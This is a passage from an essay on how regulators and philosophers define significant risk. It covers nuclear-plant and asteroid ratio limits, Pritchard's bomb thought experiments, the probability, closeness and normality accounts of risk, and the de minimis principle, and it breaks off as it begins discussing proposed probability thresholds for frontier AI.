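### A limit of 0.1% for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used a ratio to the background in 1986, when it limited cancer risk near nuclear plants to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. It wanted plants to add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. For people within about a mile of a plant, it similarly limited the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.

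Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, so the accident limit came to about 5 in 10 million a year, a quarter of the cancer limit.

A ratio of 0.1% equals −3 on the Palermo scale. On 23 February 2025, when astronomers lowered 2024 YR4 to level 0 on the Torino scale, its Palermo rating was −3.08. The asteroid became a matter for specialists at almost the same ratio of risk to background that is the limit for a nuclear plant. The two backgrounds are too different for this to show that 0.1% is a natural boundary. It makes sense to treat the same ratio more strictly for a plant, because its owners choose to impose the risk and can be required to reduce it.

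Both formulas become adjusted cutoffs when officials tie a decision to a particular ratio. The permitted probability then changes with context, but without leaving each case to an official's discretion. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, which is an advantage over a general instruction to consider the circumstances.

### When the background is already dangerous

A limit based on a ratio becomes looser as other risks grow. Suppose pollution from an old smelter has doubled the rate of fatal cancer in a town, from 2 in 1,000 a year to 4 in 1,000. If regulators apply the 0.1% limit to the local rate, a new plant would be allowed to add a risk of 4 in 1 million a year instead of 2 in 1 million. Among 100,000 residents, the permitted number of deaths from the plant would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. The limit would therefore give less protection to people whom pollution has already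 harmed.

Using the national average would fix this problem, but the national average can also rise. If regulators let each new hazard add 0.1% to the total risk, and that total includes hazards they have already approved, about 700 hazards would double it even though each one met the limit. Regulators could slow this growth by fixing the background at its level on a certain date, or stop it by setting one limit for all new hazards together.

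An agency with a limited budget may save more lives by paying less attention to a small risk and dealing with the larger risks around it first. This is an argument about priorities, and it depends on the agency actually spending the money on those larger risks. Preventing 0.2 deaths a year does nearly the same good in a dangerous town as in a safe one, and a high background risk does not excuse the owner of the plant for adding to it.

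This objection applies less to the asteroid scale because its purpose is to set priorities. If background impacts were ten times as common, 2024 YR4 would have scored about −1.2 at its peak, even though the chance of a disaster on 22 December 2032 would have been the same for the people in the corridor. But astronomers would have had many more objects to follow and good reason to give each one less telescope time.

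The rating also depends on which hazards count as background. Chesley and colleagues counted all impacts, including those from asteroids that astronomers have already found. If they had counted only undiscovered objects, the background would shrink as surveys found more of them, and the same threat would be rated higher each year. Counting all impacts keeps ratings comparable over time, but it can make a threat look smaller than it would against the undiscovered objects alone. If surveys had already found half of the objects in the background and ruled out impacts from them, comparing 2024 YR4 with the other half would have raised its peak rating from −0.17 to +0.13. AI companies face a similar choice when they compare a new model with a baseline, such as the tools already available.

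Chesley and colleagues partly avoided the problem by proposing a second measure that leaves out the background altogether. They multiplied the probability of an impact by its energy, and suggested that an expected energy above 10 kilotons within the next few decades should prompt determined efforts to observe the object. At its peak, 2024 YR4 had an expected energy of:

0.031 × 7.8 megatons ≈ 0.24 megatons, or 240 kilotons

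This is 24 times their level, regardless of what else might hit Earth before 2032. A regulator could likewise limit both the ratio and the added risk itself, so that a plant in the polluted town would still have to keep its added risk below 2 in 1 million.

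## Two bombs with the same odds: what probability may leave out

The asteroid ratings compare one probability with another, and the cutoffs for chemicals and accidents are also probabilities. In 2015 the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued that probability is the wrong measure of risk. He described two bombs that would do the same harm and had the same odds of exploding, and he judged one "clearly far more risky" than the other. If he is right, a fixed probability cutoff cannot define significance, because both bombs would fall on the same side of it.

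In both cases an evil scientist has hidden a large bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. The lottery bomb explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. There are 13,983,816 ways to draw six numbers from 49, so the odds are about one in fourteen million.

The coincidence bomb explodes only if three bizarre things all happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs, or about two kilometres. The football club Accrington Stanley must beat Manchester United by at least ten goals. And the Queen must spontaneously say a complete sentence in Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of all three happening are also one in fourteen million, but thinks that anyone forced to choose between the two bombs should prefer this one.

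### Risk as probability

On the standard account, one event is a higher risk than another if it is more probable given the evidence. The two bombs are therefore equally risky. Multiplying the probability by the size of the harm would not change this, because the harm is the same for both.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, suggest several reasons why someone might feel otherwise even if this account is correct. People tend to think easily imagined events are more likely, and a lottery result is easier to imagine than the three bizarre events, which need a long story to make sense of them. People who follow sport may also prefer a bet on horses and football to a bet on pure chance.

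Another possible reason is that readers don't believe the stated odds for the coincidence bomb. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 against a small club, Newport County, drawing Manchester City in the FA Cup and beating them by at least ten goals. If each of Pritchard's three events has a chance of about 1 in 5,000, and they are independent, the chance of all three is:

(1/5,000)³ = 1 in 125 billion

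The coincidence bomb would then be about 9,000 times less likely to explode than the lottery bomb. The standard account explains why readers who silently replace Pritchard's figure with a realistic one should fear the lottery bomb more.

The standard account also works well for two other cases from the same paper. In one, a person who wants to drill a hole in a 1970s house in Western Australia wonders whether there is asbestos in the wall. If surveyors had found asbestos in 30 of 100 similar houses, the risk would be about 30%, and the driller could use that figure without knowing what is in the wall. In the other case, a bomb explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. There are about 1.12 billion possible draws, so this billion-to-one bomb is about 80 times less likely to explode than the lottery bomb. On the standard account it is a much smaller risk, and most people would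 surely agree.

Probability fits less well with a habit that Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning, in which people conclude that an outcome is low risk because each way it could happen is low risk. Courts seem to reason like this. To convict someone of theft, a jury typically has to be sure that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it for good and did not have the owner's permission. Suppose there is a 5% chance of error on each point, and the three are independent. The chance that the defendant is innocent is then:

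1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A jury could therefore be nearly sure of each point and still run a considerable risk of convicting an innocent person. Ebert and colleagues accept that the courts may need to change, but they see the courts' current practice as a reason to consider other accounts.

### Risk as closeness

Pritchard proposes to measure risk by how little the world would have to change for the harm to occur. Philosophers describe such changes using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The risk of an explosion depends on the possible world most similar to the actual one in which the bomb explodes. The more similar that world is, the higher the risk. The lottery bomb explodes in a world where a few balls fall differently and everything else is the same. The coincidence bomb explodes only in worlds where the race, the match and the speech all go very differently,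 so on this measure it is a lower risk.

Closeness and probability usually go together. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of an unreliable old car, which could easily break down and is also quite likely to. Lotteries are an exception, because any set of numbers could come up as easily as any other, however many sets there are. The billion-to-one bomb and the lottery bomb both need six balls to fall in the right way, so they are equally risky on the closeness account. The billion-to-one bomb also counts as riskier than the coincidence bomb, even though the coincidence bomb is about 80 times as likely to explode on Pritchard's figures.

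The asbestos wall is a more serious problem. No world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so the risk that the wall contains asbestos is as high as a risk can be if it does, and lower if it doesn't. In *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, Mace and O'Sullivan add a neighbour with the same kind of house and the same evidence, but no asbestos in the wall. By Pritchard's measure the neighbours face different risks, although they should take the same precautions before drilling.

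Pritchard replied in 2022 that risk is an objective feature of the world, which people can reasonably misjudge. The neighbours could therefore reasonably make the same estimate even though their actual risks differ. Martin Smith, one of Ebert's co-authors, argued in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that the problem remains. On Pritchard's account, a driller can reasonably judge the risk to be low only if she can reasonably judge that the wall contains no asbestos. If she could already judge that, she would not need to ask about the risk. Smith's reply seems right for regulators, who have to set a limit before knowing whether the harm will happen.

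*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, which defends the standard account, objects that the closeness account underrates the risk of radical change. Inventions such as the telephone and the car transformed the world, and a transformed world is by definition very different from the present one. The closeness account would therefore rate any such change as low risk in advance, including a catastrophe caused by AI. Pritchard could answer that risk depends on the size of the change needed to bring the event about, which may be small even if the consequences are enormous. But he would have to explain how to measure that change for a technology nobody has built yet.

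### Risk as normality

Ebert and colleagues propose a third account, on which risk depends on how normal the harm would be. They call an event normal if, given the evidence, it could happen without calling for special explanation, even if it is improbable. A particular set of six lottery numbers coming up is normal in this sense, because some set had to come up. When the lights in a house flicker or a car fails to start, there has to be some specific explanation, such as faulty wiring or a dead battery, so these events are less normal. A harm that would need no special explanation is a high risk, and the more explanation it would need, the lower the risk.

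On this account, Pritchard is right about his two bombs, since an explosion of the coincidence bomb would need a lot of explanation. The account also avoids his difficulty with the wall, because the driller can judge the risk from her evidence alone. If asbestos was a common building material when the house was built, finding some would need no special explanation, so the risk is high. If a surveyor has tested the wall and found none, any asbestos there would mean the test had gone wrong, so the risk is low.

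The account does less well if the driller has only statistics. Suppose 90% of the houses on one street and 1% on another contain asbestos, and nothing visible distinguishes the affected houses. On either street, a house could just happen to be one of those with asbestos, so normality gives no clear reason to rate the risks differently.

The billion-to-one bomb shows the same weakness. Its winning numbers would need no more explanation than the lottery bomb's, so the two bombs count as equally risky. By the same reasoning, a bomb that explodes if a fair die lands on six would be no riskier than the lottery bomb, although it is more than two million times as likely to explode.

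Closeness and normality both support checklist reasoning, because they rate the risk of at least one of several harms as equal to the highest of the separate risks. That may suit the courts, but it is a bad rule for regulating hazards. Hundreds of hazards that each add 0.1% to a town's background risk can together double it, and a regulator who rated the group no higher than its riskiest member would miss this.

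*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* adds an argument about choices over time. Suppose a coincidence bomb would kill 1,001 people and a lottery bomb with the same odds would kill 1,000. If the difference in normality outweighs the one extra death, the coincidence bomb still counts as the smaller risk. A government that always accepted the smaller risk in this sense would lose more lives in the long run. The same argument also counts against measuring risk by closeness. Ebert and colleagues do not recommend using normality alone, and Smith has since limited its role to deciding which risks a person may ignore.

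### What 105 people thought of the bombs

Pritchard relied on his own reaction to the two bombs, so Ebert and colleagues ran a survey to find out how many people share it. They recruited 106 native English speakers in the UK online and excluded one with a background in philosophy. Participants read both scenarios, each of which gave the odds as 1 in 14 million. They then imagined being among the people the bomb might affect and said which scenario they preferred, if either. They also said whether the risk of the bomb detonating was the same in both scenarios or higher in one.

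The table shows how often each combination of the two answers occurred. Some of the counts were reconstructed from the percentages and test statistics in the paper.

| Preference | Equal risk | Lottery bomb riskier | Coincidence bomb riskier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence bomb | 21 | 33 | 1 | 55 |
| Lottery bomb | 8 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| No preference | 32 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 61 | 34 | 10 | 105 |

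Just over half preferred the coincidence bomb, as Pritchard did, but only about a third agreed with him that the lottery bomb was riskier. Most thought the risks were equal. Of the 55 people who preferred the coincidence bomb, 21 rated the two as equally risky, so they must have had some other reason for their preference. Therefore, if people would rather face one hazard than another, a regulator cannot assume they think it is less risky.

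The result gives some support to the standard account, but the survey's design may have contributed to it. Participants had just read that the odds were the same, and the wording of the question about "the risk of the bomb detonating" encouraged them to repeat this. The 34 people who thought the lottery bomb was riskier may have been thinking of normality or doubted the stated odds. The survey did not record what odds they believed. A better test would use two hazards with equal odds that participants could check for themselves.

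### Different accounts for different decisions

Ebert and colleagues suggest that probability and normality may both be legitimate ways to understand risk, but they do not settle when to use each. Mace and O'Sullivan approach this question by asking what the concept of risk is for. They answer that it helps people make decisions that reduce harm when they are unsure what will happen, and they argue that it takes different forms because people face different kinds of decision.

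Their main example is a woman deciding whether to run a marathon who worries that her heart might stop. She has no symptoms, but the conditions that cause most of these deaths often have none. Closeness doesn't help her, because the answer depends on whether she has a hidden condition, and she doesn't know that. Probability helps a little, since about 1 in 100,000 marathon runners dies this way. But Mace and O'Sullivan think that she would struggle to work out the figure for someone of her age, sex and medical history, and that even with it she wouldn't know whether she will be one of those who die. Normality gives her a quick answer. As far as she knows she is healthy, so her death would call for special explanation, and the risk is low.

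A city councillor deciding whether to hold the marathon needs to know how many deaths to expect. Each runner's death would be abnormal, so by that standard the risk that somebody dies is low too. But with 10,000 runners, the expected number of deaths is 0.1, or about one for every ten marathons. The councillor wants fewer deaths, normal or not, and can use statistics to help prevent them. In one study, 88% of runners who survived a cardiac arrest had been treated with an automated defibrillator at the scene, compared with 35% of those who died.

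Mace and O'Sullivan apply closeness only to cases where nobody's evidence matters. If an undetected asteroid is heading for Earth, the risk is in one sense high, although an impact is neither probable nor normal on anyone's evidence. They include Pritchard's bombs among these cases because his readers are only spectators. They accept his verdict, although most survey participants did not.

Mace and O'Sullivan's argument is convincing about the councillor but less so about the runner, who has a 50% chance of having inherited a parent's heart condition. They argue that she can recognise the danger by considering normality but not probability, because her overall chance of dying is still low. Their own figures suggest that she could also recognise it from the probability. They suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 runners have the condition and that all the expected deaths, 0.5 per race, are among those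 1,000. A runner with the condition then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying, and one with a 50% chance of having it has a 1 in 4,000 chance. That is 25 times the average for all runners, and a good reason to see a doctor before the race.

Normality may still be a useful shortcut for someone without figures. But a regulator is in the councillor's position, and so is a company whose product reaches millions of people. If Mace and O'Sullivan are right, both should rely mainly on probability.

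### Which possibilities count

Context could also affect significance earlier, by determining which possibilities people need to consider. Philosophers developed this idea to explain knowledge. In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge*, first published in 1981, Dretske (2009) points out that knowing a fact does not come in degrees. If two people both know that today is Friday, neither knows it better than the other.

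Dretske compares "know" with words such as "flat" and "empty". A flat surface has no bumps and an empty house has nothing in it, but what counts as a bump or a thing depends on context. A carpet fitter cannot truthfully call a house empty if the carpets are still there, but a removal firm can.

*Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) uses the same idea to define knowledge. A person knows something if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring". "We" are the people discussing what the person knows. Suppose a laboratory has found no asbestos in a sample from the wall. The driller's friends can say she knows the wall is safe, even though her evidence does not rule out a conspiracy among the technicians.

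One of Lewis's rules is that people cannot properly ignore a possibility while they are considering it, because they are not ignoring it at all. Once somebody seriously raises the conspiracy, the friends can no longer truthfully say that the driller knows the wall is safe, at least until they stop thinking about it.

Lewis was writing about knowledge, but a similar account of risk would say that a hazard is insignificant if people may properly ignore every way it could do serious harm. This seems to reward inattention, because the manager of a chemical factory could make a corroded valve insignificant by never thinking about it, and a company could do the same for a dangerous product by keeping it out of the news.

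Lewis's other rules prevent this, because ignoring a possibility is not enough to make ignoring it proper. Three of them forbid ignoring certain possibilities:

- Actuality: nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case. If the valve is leaking, the leak counts even if nobody has noticed it.
- Belief: a possibility counts if the person gives it a high enough degree of belief, or ought to on the evidence. An inspection report that describes the corrosion would be enough, even if the manager never read it.
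- Resemblance: if one possibility counts, so does another that is strikingly similar to it. If the same type of valve has burst at another factory, the manager has to consider that this one might burst too.

Lewis also allows people to presume that perception, memory and testimony are reliable, that samples are representative and that the best explanation of the evidence is true. They may usually ignore possibilities that everyone around them ignores. Evidence can override this last permission, which would otherwise excuse a whole industry that had grown careless. Eight drivers had passed the Ladbroke Grove signal at red in the years before the crash, so the railway could not properly ignore the chance that another would.

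The rule of belief is the most useful of the three for a regulator. Nobody can apply the rule of actuality without knowing the facts, which is also the drawback of closeness. Belief depends on the evidence, and Lewis adds that when a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree of belief may be high enough. Jurors may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, but not if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. The same rule fits Hansson's refusal to let somebody pull the trigger of a revolver he had just checked. In effect, the rule sets a probability cutoff that falls as the possible harm grows, although Lewis gives no numbers.

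Resemblance would cause trouble if a regulator used it to decide when to act. Lewis uses it to explain why lottery ticket holders do not know that they will lose, however long the odds. Nobody may ignore the ticket that will actually win, and every other ticket resembles it, so holders may not ignore the possibility that their own will win. By the same reasoning, nobody may ignore the lottery bomb or the billion-to-one bomb, while the coincidence bomb might be far-fetched enough to ignore. This matches Pritchard's ranking and has the same flaw, because no odds would be long enough for a regulator to ignore a lottery-style risk. A possibility can belong on the list and still be too unlikely to justify spending money on it.

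If attention made a risk significant, anyone could make a remote hazard count by talking about it, which is the opposite of the problem with the corroded valve. Lewis discusses a defence lawyer who raises a far-fetched possibility that the jurors would rather ignore. He says the most important questions for them are how strongly they should believe each possibility and whether they should convict, and that whether they can truly be said to "know" matters less. Similarly, publicity may give a regulator reason to investigate a hazard, but the decision to act should depend on what the evidence shows.

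Lewis also considers a critic who would change the definition to exclude any possibility that people could properly have ignored, even if somebody has since raised it. He does not claim to refute this critic. The critic's version suits a regulator better, because an official who has investigated an alarming rumour and found nothing in it can disregard it, even if newspapers keep reporting it.

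## A short drive to the shops: may small risks be ignored?

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines noticing while cooking that he is missing an ingredient and wondering whether to drive to the local shops. He thinks about how long the trip would take, whether he could manage without the ingredient and whether the shops might be closed. He knows he could cause a fatal crash but doesn't think seriously about it, because the risk on a short, familiar drive seems too small to include in the decision.

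Lewis's rules cover the possibilities that people may ignore when they claim to know something. Under the de minimis principle, people may likewise ignore a risk when they make a decision if the risk is small enough. Usually this means that its probability is below a cutoff, though some versions use the expected harm instead. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A person who ignores a risk leaves it out of the decision, whereas a patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine works well has weighed the risk against the benefit.

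In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it.

### Why people ignore small risks

Suppose the drive to the shops has a 1 in 20 million chance of killing somebody. British road planners once valued preventing a death at £1 million. At that value, counting the risk would add 5p to the cost of the trip. Working that out would take more effort than 5p is worth and would hardly ever change the decision.

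In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the law professor Matthew Adler is sceptical of cutoffs but gives an example where he thinks one is inevitable. Infinitely many curves could describe how a chemical's risk changes with the dose, and analysts can't consider them all, so they have to drop the least probable ones.

Government agencies also have too few staff to study every hazard they must deal with. *Hazards: Technology and Fairness*, a 1986 book from the National Academies Press, presents cutoffs as a way to set priorities, which avoids the awkward question of who finds a risk acceptable. It adds that agencies generally apply cutoffs to uncertain risks that they believe they have estimated cautiously. The true risk may therefore be well below the estimate.

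Smith's argument is more ambitious. He imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he refuses. Smith doesn't believe the threat, but he can't completely rule it out. Under expected utility theory, the best-known theory of rational choice, he should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action and choose the action with the highest total. If the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the war would kill four billion people, the expected number of deaths from refusing is four. The theory therefore implies that Smith should hand over his wallet, which seems absurd. Assuming a lower probability may not help, because the war could also be worse than he assumed.

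These arguments support different claims. The 5p calculation justifies leaving out a risk when including it would make no difference to the decision. The story of the stranger is supposed to justify leaving one out even when including it would reverse the decision. A supporter of expected utility can accept the first claim and question the numbers behind the second. Larger threats are usually less believable, and if the probability falls faster than the threatened harm grows, the expected harm gets smaller. Smith himself says the example is not decisive.

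### Splitting one large risk into many small ones

Small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a person faces a million independent hazards, each with a 9 in 10 million chance of harming them. Every hazard is below a cutoff of 1 in 1 million. If *p* is the chance of harm from one hazard, the chance of escaping it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of escaping all *n* hazards is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harm is therefore:

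1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.0000009)^1,000,000 ≈ 59%

With ten million such hazards, the chance of harm would be 99.99%. A person who applied the cutoff to each hazard separately would ignore an almost certain harm.

Few people face a million separate hazards, but the same calculation applies to repeated exposure to one. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. If he followed Buffon's advice and ignored the risk each day, he would never prepare for the larger yearly risk, for example by making a will.

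Lundgren and Stefánsson first argue that no single cutoff could suit every situation, because the cutoff has to depend on the context, including how many people face the risk. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a fatal lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion would kill about 100 million, although the philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of that size is negligible.

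Basing the cutoff on what scientists can detect doesn't work either, as Lundgren and Stefánsson point out. Extra deaths from a disease are harder to detect where it is already common, so the rule could ignore a substance there but not elsewhere, even though the substance would kill the same proportion of people in both places.

If the cutoff depends on context, somebody has to choose the context. Suppose a country has 10,000 towns of 10,000 people each, and a new chemical gives every resident an independent 1 in 20 million chance of dying. The chance of a death in any one town is about 1 in 2,000, which a town council might ignore. Across the country, the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. If every council applies the principle to its own town, together they ignore a chemical that is almost certain to kill someone.

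Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that if a regulator applied the principle to the whole country, which is the obvious solution, they would have to consider everyone the chemical might affect in the long run, together with the other chemicals that companies may introduce later. Nobody can do that calculation, so defenders of the principle face a dilemma. The principle can lead people to ignore a certain death when they apply it locally, but applying it globally is too difficult for the people it was supposed to help.

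Describing a risk in more detail can also divide it into smaller ones. In another of Smith's examples, a man wants to drill into a wall, and 1 in 10,000 similar houses contains asbestos. Half of those contain blue asbestos and half contain brown, which is equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, he may ignore the risk of blue asbestos and the risk of brown asbestos, at 1 in 20,000 each, but not the combined risk. If he distinguishes each possible quantity and mixture of dust, every outcome of drilling falls below the cutoff, including the harmless ones, and he has nothing left to base a decision on.

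Expected utility theory avoids this problem because two chances of 1 in 20,000 count for as much as one chance of 1 in 10,000. The asbestos case is a particularly clear objection to a cutoff as a theory of significance, because the wall is equally dangerous however the man describes it.

### Strong evidence for a small risk

In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defended the principle against these criticisms, calling it a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They noted that the debate had mostly relied on probabilities, and also considered approaches to risk that focus on uncertainty.

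Uncertainty matters because the same probability can rest on very different knowledge. A person may know that one coin is fair but know only that another has two heads or two tails. The chance of heads is 50% for both, but the first estimate has much better support. A cautious regulator could therefore require strong evidence that a risk is small before ignoring it.

That requirement would prevent the mistake of dismissing a hazard because of a low estimate that was little more than a guess. But it doesn't solve the problem of small risks adding up. Even if scientists had perfect evidence that the chemical's risk was 1 in 20 million for each person, the country should still expect five deaths. Lundgren and Stefánsson had argued in their original article that whatever strength of evidence a cutoff requires, the same problems arise for the risks that meet the requirement. They later clarified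 their dilemma in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022).

Aven and Seif's appeal to practice is harder to dismiss, because a cutoff may still work as a rule even if it fails as a definition. But the rule would need to include a way to decide which risks to add together.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith still allows people to ignore some risks, but he selects those risks by how abnormal they are. On the normality account he helped to develop, an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. He gives each outcome a rank, starting at 0 for the most normal, and sets a cutoff. A person may leave out every outcome above the cutoff, adjust the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1, and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Smith also allows people to use ordinary expected utility, without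 ignoring any outcomes.

This deals with the asbestos problem. The rank of "blue or brown" is the lower of the two separate ranks:

rank(*X* or *Y*) = min(rank(*X*), rank(*Y*))

If the man may not ignore asbestos, there must be at least one type he may not ignore, so he can no longer justify ignoring the danger by dividing it into types.

Smith thinks his theory also explains a difference between driving and gambling with someone's life. He would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite the slight risk of killing someone. He would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery that kills them if a marked ticket is drawn, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was safer than the drive. A fatal crash would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, but the marked ticket could be drawn as easily as any other. Another explanation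 is that people object to a device designed to kill, whatever its odds.

Treating lotteries this way has the same drawback for regulators as Lewis's rule of resemblance. They might never be allowed to ignore a chemical that causes cancer at random, even if its risk were as small as the orange dye's.

Smith also acknowledges that his theory can underrate combined risks. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would be abnormal. By Smith's formula, the collapse is as abnormal as a single support's failure, so a person deciding whether to live there might be allowed to ignore it. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Smith leaves this problem open, and notes that a probability cutoff has the same flaw because somebody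 could split the risk of collapse into parts small enough to fall below the cutoff.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raised three further objections. One concerns two playground paints that are identical except that the first contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. The second paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if a child with the condition visits the playground. Anyone who ignores the possibility of cancer will still rate the paints as equal. Ignoring risks below a probability cutoff leads to the same mistake if the condition is rare enough.

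Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* suggests using ordinary expected utility to break ties. The buyer would then have to choose the safer paint, but only if the paints were exactly equal in every other way. Suppose the chemical gives each of 10,000 children a 1 in 10 million chance of fatal cancer. The expected number of deaths is 0.001, so at £1 million per death, removing the risk is worth £1,000. Yet if the safer paint costs a penny more, there is no tie to break, and Smith's theory lets the buyer ignore the risk and choose the cheaper paint.

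This is close to Lundgren and Stefánsson's second objection, that people should not ignore risks they could easily avoid. They give the examples of diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, which depart from the body's normal functioning but have effective treatments. Smith replies that whether an outcome is abnormal depends on the evidence. A doctor would need a special explanation for a patient's symptoms if the patient did not have the disease. A person with no symptoms or known tick bite may reasonably ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease when booking a holiday.

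Smith's reply works for the holiday, but a health service that screens babies for hypothyroidism faces a different decision. Most babies look healthy, and the disease would be surprising in any one of them. The service still has good reason to test them all, because it can expect to find some cases and treat them cheaply.

The third objection is that the worst outcomes may be the most abnormal. Radon, a radioactive gas, escapes from some building materials, usually in small amounts. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that extreme levels would be both abnormal and especially harmful, so Smith's theory would let people ignore the levels that matter most. Smith answers that a low average does not make a high reading abnormal. If inspectors had thoroughly tested the materials and found them safe, a high level would need explaining, and ignoring that possibility might be reasonable.

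He accepts that his theory can still permit people to ignore a possible catastrophe, and gives an example where he thinks they should. A shopper is choosing between two shops. The route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting urgent negotiations and causing a nuclear war. Considering this possibility could make the shopper choose the other shop, which is farther away and more expensive.

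Smith is probably right about the shopper, who has no real evidence about which route makes war more likely. A nuclear safety regulator has much better evidence about how reactors fail. Engineers design reactors to prevent a major release of radiation, so any such release would be abnormal and need a special explanation. A regulator that ignored abnormal outcomes might therefore ignore the accidents it was set up to prevent. Smith could choose a higher cutoff for reactors, but Lundgren and Stefánsson object that freely adjusting the cutoff amounts to deciding each case separately, so the theory no longer helps anyone decide what to ignore.

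### Cutoffs as working rules

Adler examines whether American agencies can justify the cutoffs they already use. He includes the cancer risk limits of about one in a million, and says OSHA declines to regulate workplace risks substantially below 1 in 1,000. He also includes rules that do not look like probability cutoffs. For food additives that do not cause cancer, the FDA typically takes the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals and divides it by 100. Harm is very unlikely at the resulting dose, but the agency never calculates how unlikely.

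Officials who plan flood defences often use the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. If someone buys a house nearby and stays for 30 years, the chance of at least one flood that large in that time is about 26%, assuming the years are independent.

Adler concludes that cutoffs are hard to justify for fully rational officials who always try to do the right thing. Real officials have limited time, so some cutoffs may be justified as shortcuts. But he says nobody has developed a good method for telling useful shortcuts from harmful ones.

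His distinction helps clarify what the other objections show. The paint and asbestos examples show that a cutoff fails as a definition, because a definition has to give the right answer in every case. An agency that uses a cutoff as a practical rule can tolerate a few wrong answers if the rule saves enough time. It can also prevent some of them by deciding in advance to count all types of asbestos as one hazard.

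The problem of adding risks is more serious for agencies, but they can limit it without predicting the whole future. Suppose officials want to keep each person's total added risk below 1 in 10,000, and expect nobody to face more than 100 regulated hazards. They can set the cutoff for each hazard at 1 in 1 million:

100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

The chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so this works even if the hazards are not independent. Officials need only a reasonable upper limit on the number of hazards. If there turn out to be 1,000, the total could reach nearly 1 in 1,000, and officials would have to lower the cutoff. The National Academies Press book reports that the FDA allows for this accumulation by setting strict criteria, and that an agency could instead limit the combined risk from one factory or from everything in drinking water.

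A limit on each person's total risk would still not protect the country with 10,000 towns, where each resident's risk is tiny but five deaths are expected. Its government would also need a limit on expected deaths across the whole country. Together, the two limits answer much of Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma for a regulator, but not for a theory of which risks are truly negligible.

Even as a working rule, a cutoff that forbids officials from considering any risk below it will make them miss chances to save lives for a few pounds. Using the cutoff to set priorities is safer, because officials can study the larger risks first and still act on a smaller one when somebody points out an easy remedy.

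Adler doubts that cutoffs have the advantage of letting outsiders check whether officials have followed them, because people can dispute the risk estimate itself. For carcinogens, for example, they can dispute whether to use a bell curve or a straight line. A cutoff is a poor working rule when experts cannot agree on how to calculate the risk, or when only the company that created the hazard can calculate it.

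The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who criticised probability cutoffs in *Technological risk and small probabilities* (1985), objected to them on grounds of distribution and consent. A hazard can have a low average risk because a few people bear nearly all of it. Separate hazards can also accumulate in one place. If 200 waste sites surround a poor town and each gives its residents a 9 in 10 million risk of death, every site passes a cutoff of 1 in 1 million, but the residents' total risk is about 1 in 5,600. An agency could correct this by adding up the risks in each place before it approves another site.

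Consent is harder to include, since no company could ask permission from everybody it exposes to a tiny risk. The driver doesn't ask pedestrians for permission either, but most of them benefit from car travel or from deliveries to the same shops, and they impose similar risks on others when they drive. The people living beside the waste sites may get nothing in return. A regulator could reasonably let the driver ignore a risk of 1 in 20 million while requiring the owner of a waste site to justify the same risk to its neighbours.

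## Proposed probability limits for AI and whether they can be measured

Numerical cutoffs are hard to apply to advanced AI because experts disagree about how to calculate its risks and companies hold much of the evidence. Researchers have still proposed limits on the probability that an AI model causes serious harm, many of which draw on rules for aircraft and nuclear plants. Showing that a model meets such a limit is much harder than writing one, and nobody yet knows how to do it for the worst harms.

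### What a limit would say

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template for the most capable general-purpose systems. The chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause an amount *X* of economic damage must not rise by more than *Y* percentage points. If *H* is the size of the harm in a year, the condition is:

P(*H* ≥ *X* with the system) − P(*H* ≥ *X* without it) ≤ *Y*

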